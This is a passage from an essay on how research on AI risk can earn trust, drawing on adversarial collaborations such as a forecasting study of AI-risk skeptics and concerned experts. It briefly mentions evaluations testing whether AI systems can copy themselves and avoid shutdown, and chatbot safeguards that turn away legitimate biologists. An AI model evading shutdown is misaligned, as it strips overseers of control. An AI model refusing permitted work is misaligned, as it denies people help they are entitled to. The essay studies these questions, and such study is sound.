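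An AI laboratory trial could lose credibility in the same way because of campaign donations that its staff had nothing to do with. Separate budgets, staff and boards would let researchers show that no campaign money paid for their work. But neither experiment tested that arrangement, and a skeptic may see little difference between two accounts funded by the same donor. Donors who want people to believe their research may have to choose between funding it and funding candidates.

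Researchers can also keep advice out of their papers. The 1993 gun study would have reported the same odds ratio without its sentence on discouraging people from keeping guns at home, and that sentence made it easier to present the whole program as advocacy. The researchers could still have argued for the policy elsewhere, under their own names.

### Skeptics and worriers in one study

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, defines an adversarial collaboration as one in which scientists who disagree design a decisive test together. Neither side can easily reject the method once the results are in. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) brought together psychologists with rival theories about whether political ideology affects how people respond to evidence. They preregistered two studies with a total of 6,181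 participants and found only very small differences by ideology.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried a version of this on the question of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people who were skeptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other two skeptics and all 11 concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

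The participants' estimates hardly changed. The median skeptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to politicians and the public taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle.

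The groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better cruxes were with a skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. The skeptic's estimate would fall to about 0.4% if the sign didn't appear and rise to about 3.4% if it did, which is more than triple the original estimate but still far below 25%.

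One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown without human help. The researchers expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. Even that small change depends on skeptics believing METR, so an attack on METR's reputation could remove one of the few kinds of evidence that both groups had agreed to take seriously.

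The two groups were closer on other questions. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the skeptics 30%, for a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including very low well-being. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People whose estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of more than 100 might therefore still support some of the same precautions.

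The study has obvious weaknesses. It had 22 participants, whose views are now more than three years old, and Open Philanthropy paid for it and had staff help find the concerned participants. But a funder that wanted to spread alarm is unlikely to have wanted this result. The Forecasting Research Institute published its code and the forecasts, under aliases, in its *adversarial-collab* repository, so anyone who distrusts Open Philanthropy can redo the analysis. A slower check is under way on the institute's earlier forecasting tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that once the tournament's 2030 questions have answers, the institute can see whether the people who predicted them best have different views of the long-term danger.

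### Whose questions get studied

The most informative questions for the concerned group were mainly about AI alignment. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. They put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned researchers who study only what they find most informative may therefore produce careful work that does not change skeptics' views.

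Funders' judgment also affects which topics get priority. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after a "shallow investigation" that consisted of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already warned about the risks. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise at the time. A private charity may reasonably rely on its own judgment, but a public program needs a reason that outsiders can examine. Tucker and colleagues similarly complain that the UN panel does not explain how it ranked its topics. They note that its report concentrates on frontier models and catastrophic risk, which matches the interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

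A research program on AI's effects would be harder to call advocacy if it also studied the drawbacks of safety measures. It could count how many legitimate biologists a chatbot's safeguards turn away, measure what a yearly audit costs a small developer, or find out whether a rule delayed a useful medical tool. Opponents of regulation could use those numbers, which would give them a reason to defend the program's budget.

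Null results may help credibility most. If the study in the opening example had found no harm, the trusting reader would have gone from 50% down to 18%. The distrustful reader would have done the same, because researchers who always report harm would never have reported that result. A research group suspected of alarmism can therefore persuade even distrustful readers when it finds no harm, and this should make its later warnings more believable. Real readers may still suspect that the group publishes null results only on minor questions. A public list of every study it starts would address that suspicion.

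Industry funding can also cause distrust. Because an association of AI developers helped fund the Boston trial, a critic of AI safety should believe its main finding, but a reader who expects industry money to produce reassuring results should discount it.

### Findings that are too mild

Researchers who badly want to look neutral can mislead people. *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse et al., 2013) argues that climate scientists have tended to understate changes, partly because their profession values restraint. In 2007, the UN's climate panel projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. The range left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because scientists had no agreed way to model it. The report disclosed this omission, but a planner who took 59 centimeters as the worst case would have built too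 low. The panel's next assessment gave higher figures.

Committees also soften their conclusions because every member has to accept the text. Tucker and colleagues criticize the UN's AI panel for presenting a smooth consensus and noting only that "no member endorses every point". They would rather see the competing views side by side, with the strength of the evidence for each. That is also better for legislators, who can plan for a disagreement if they know about it.

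The Boston trial shows how much wording can matter. A cautious author could write that AI made no significant difference to novices, while an alarmed author could write that it may have made success on a typical task 2.6 times as likely. Both statements fit the data, but a fair summary would give the whole range. Researchers could also draft their main conclusion for each possible result before they see the data, and ask someone who disagrees with them to approve the wording.

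Understating a result is unlikely to buy much protection anyway, since the NRA objected even to research on gun violence around liquor stores.
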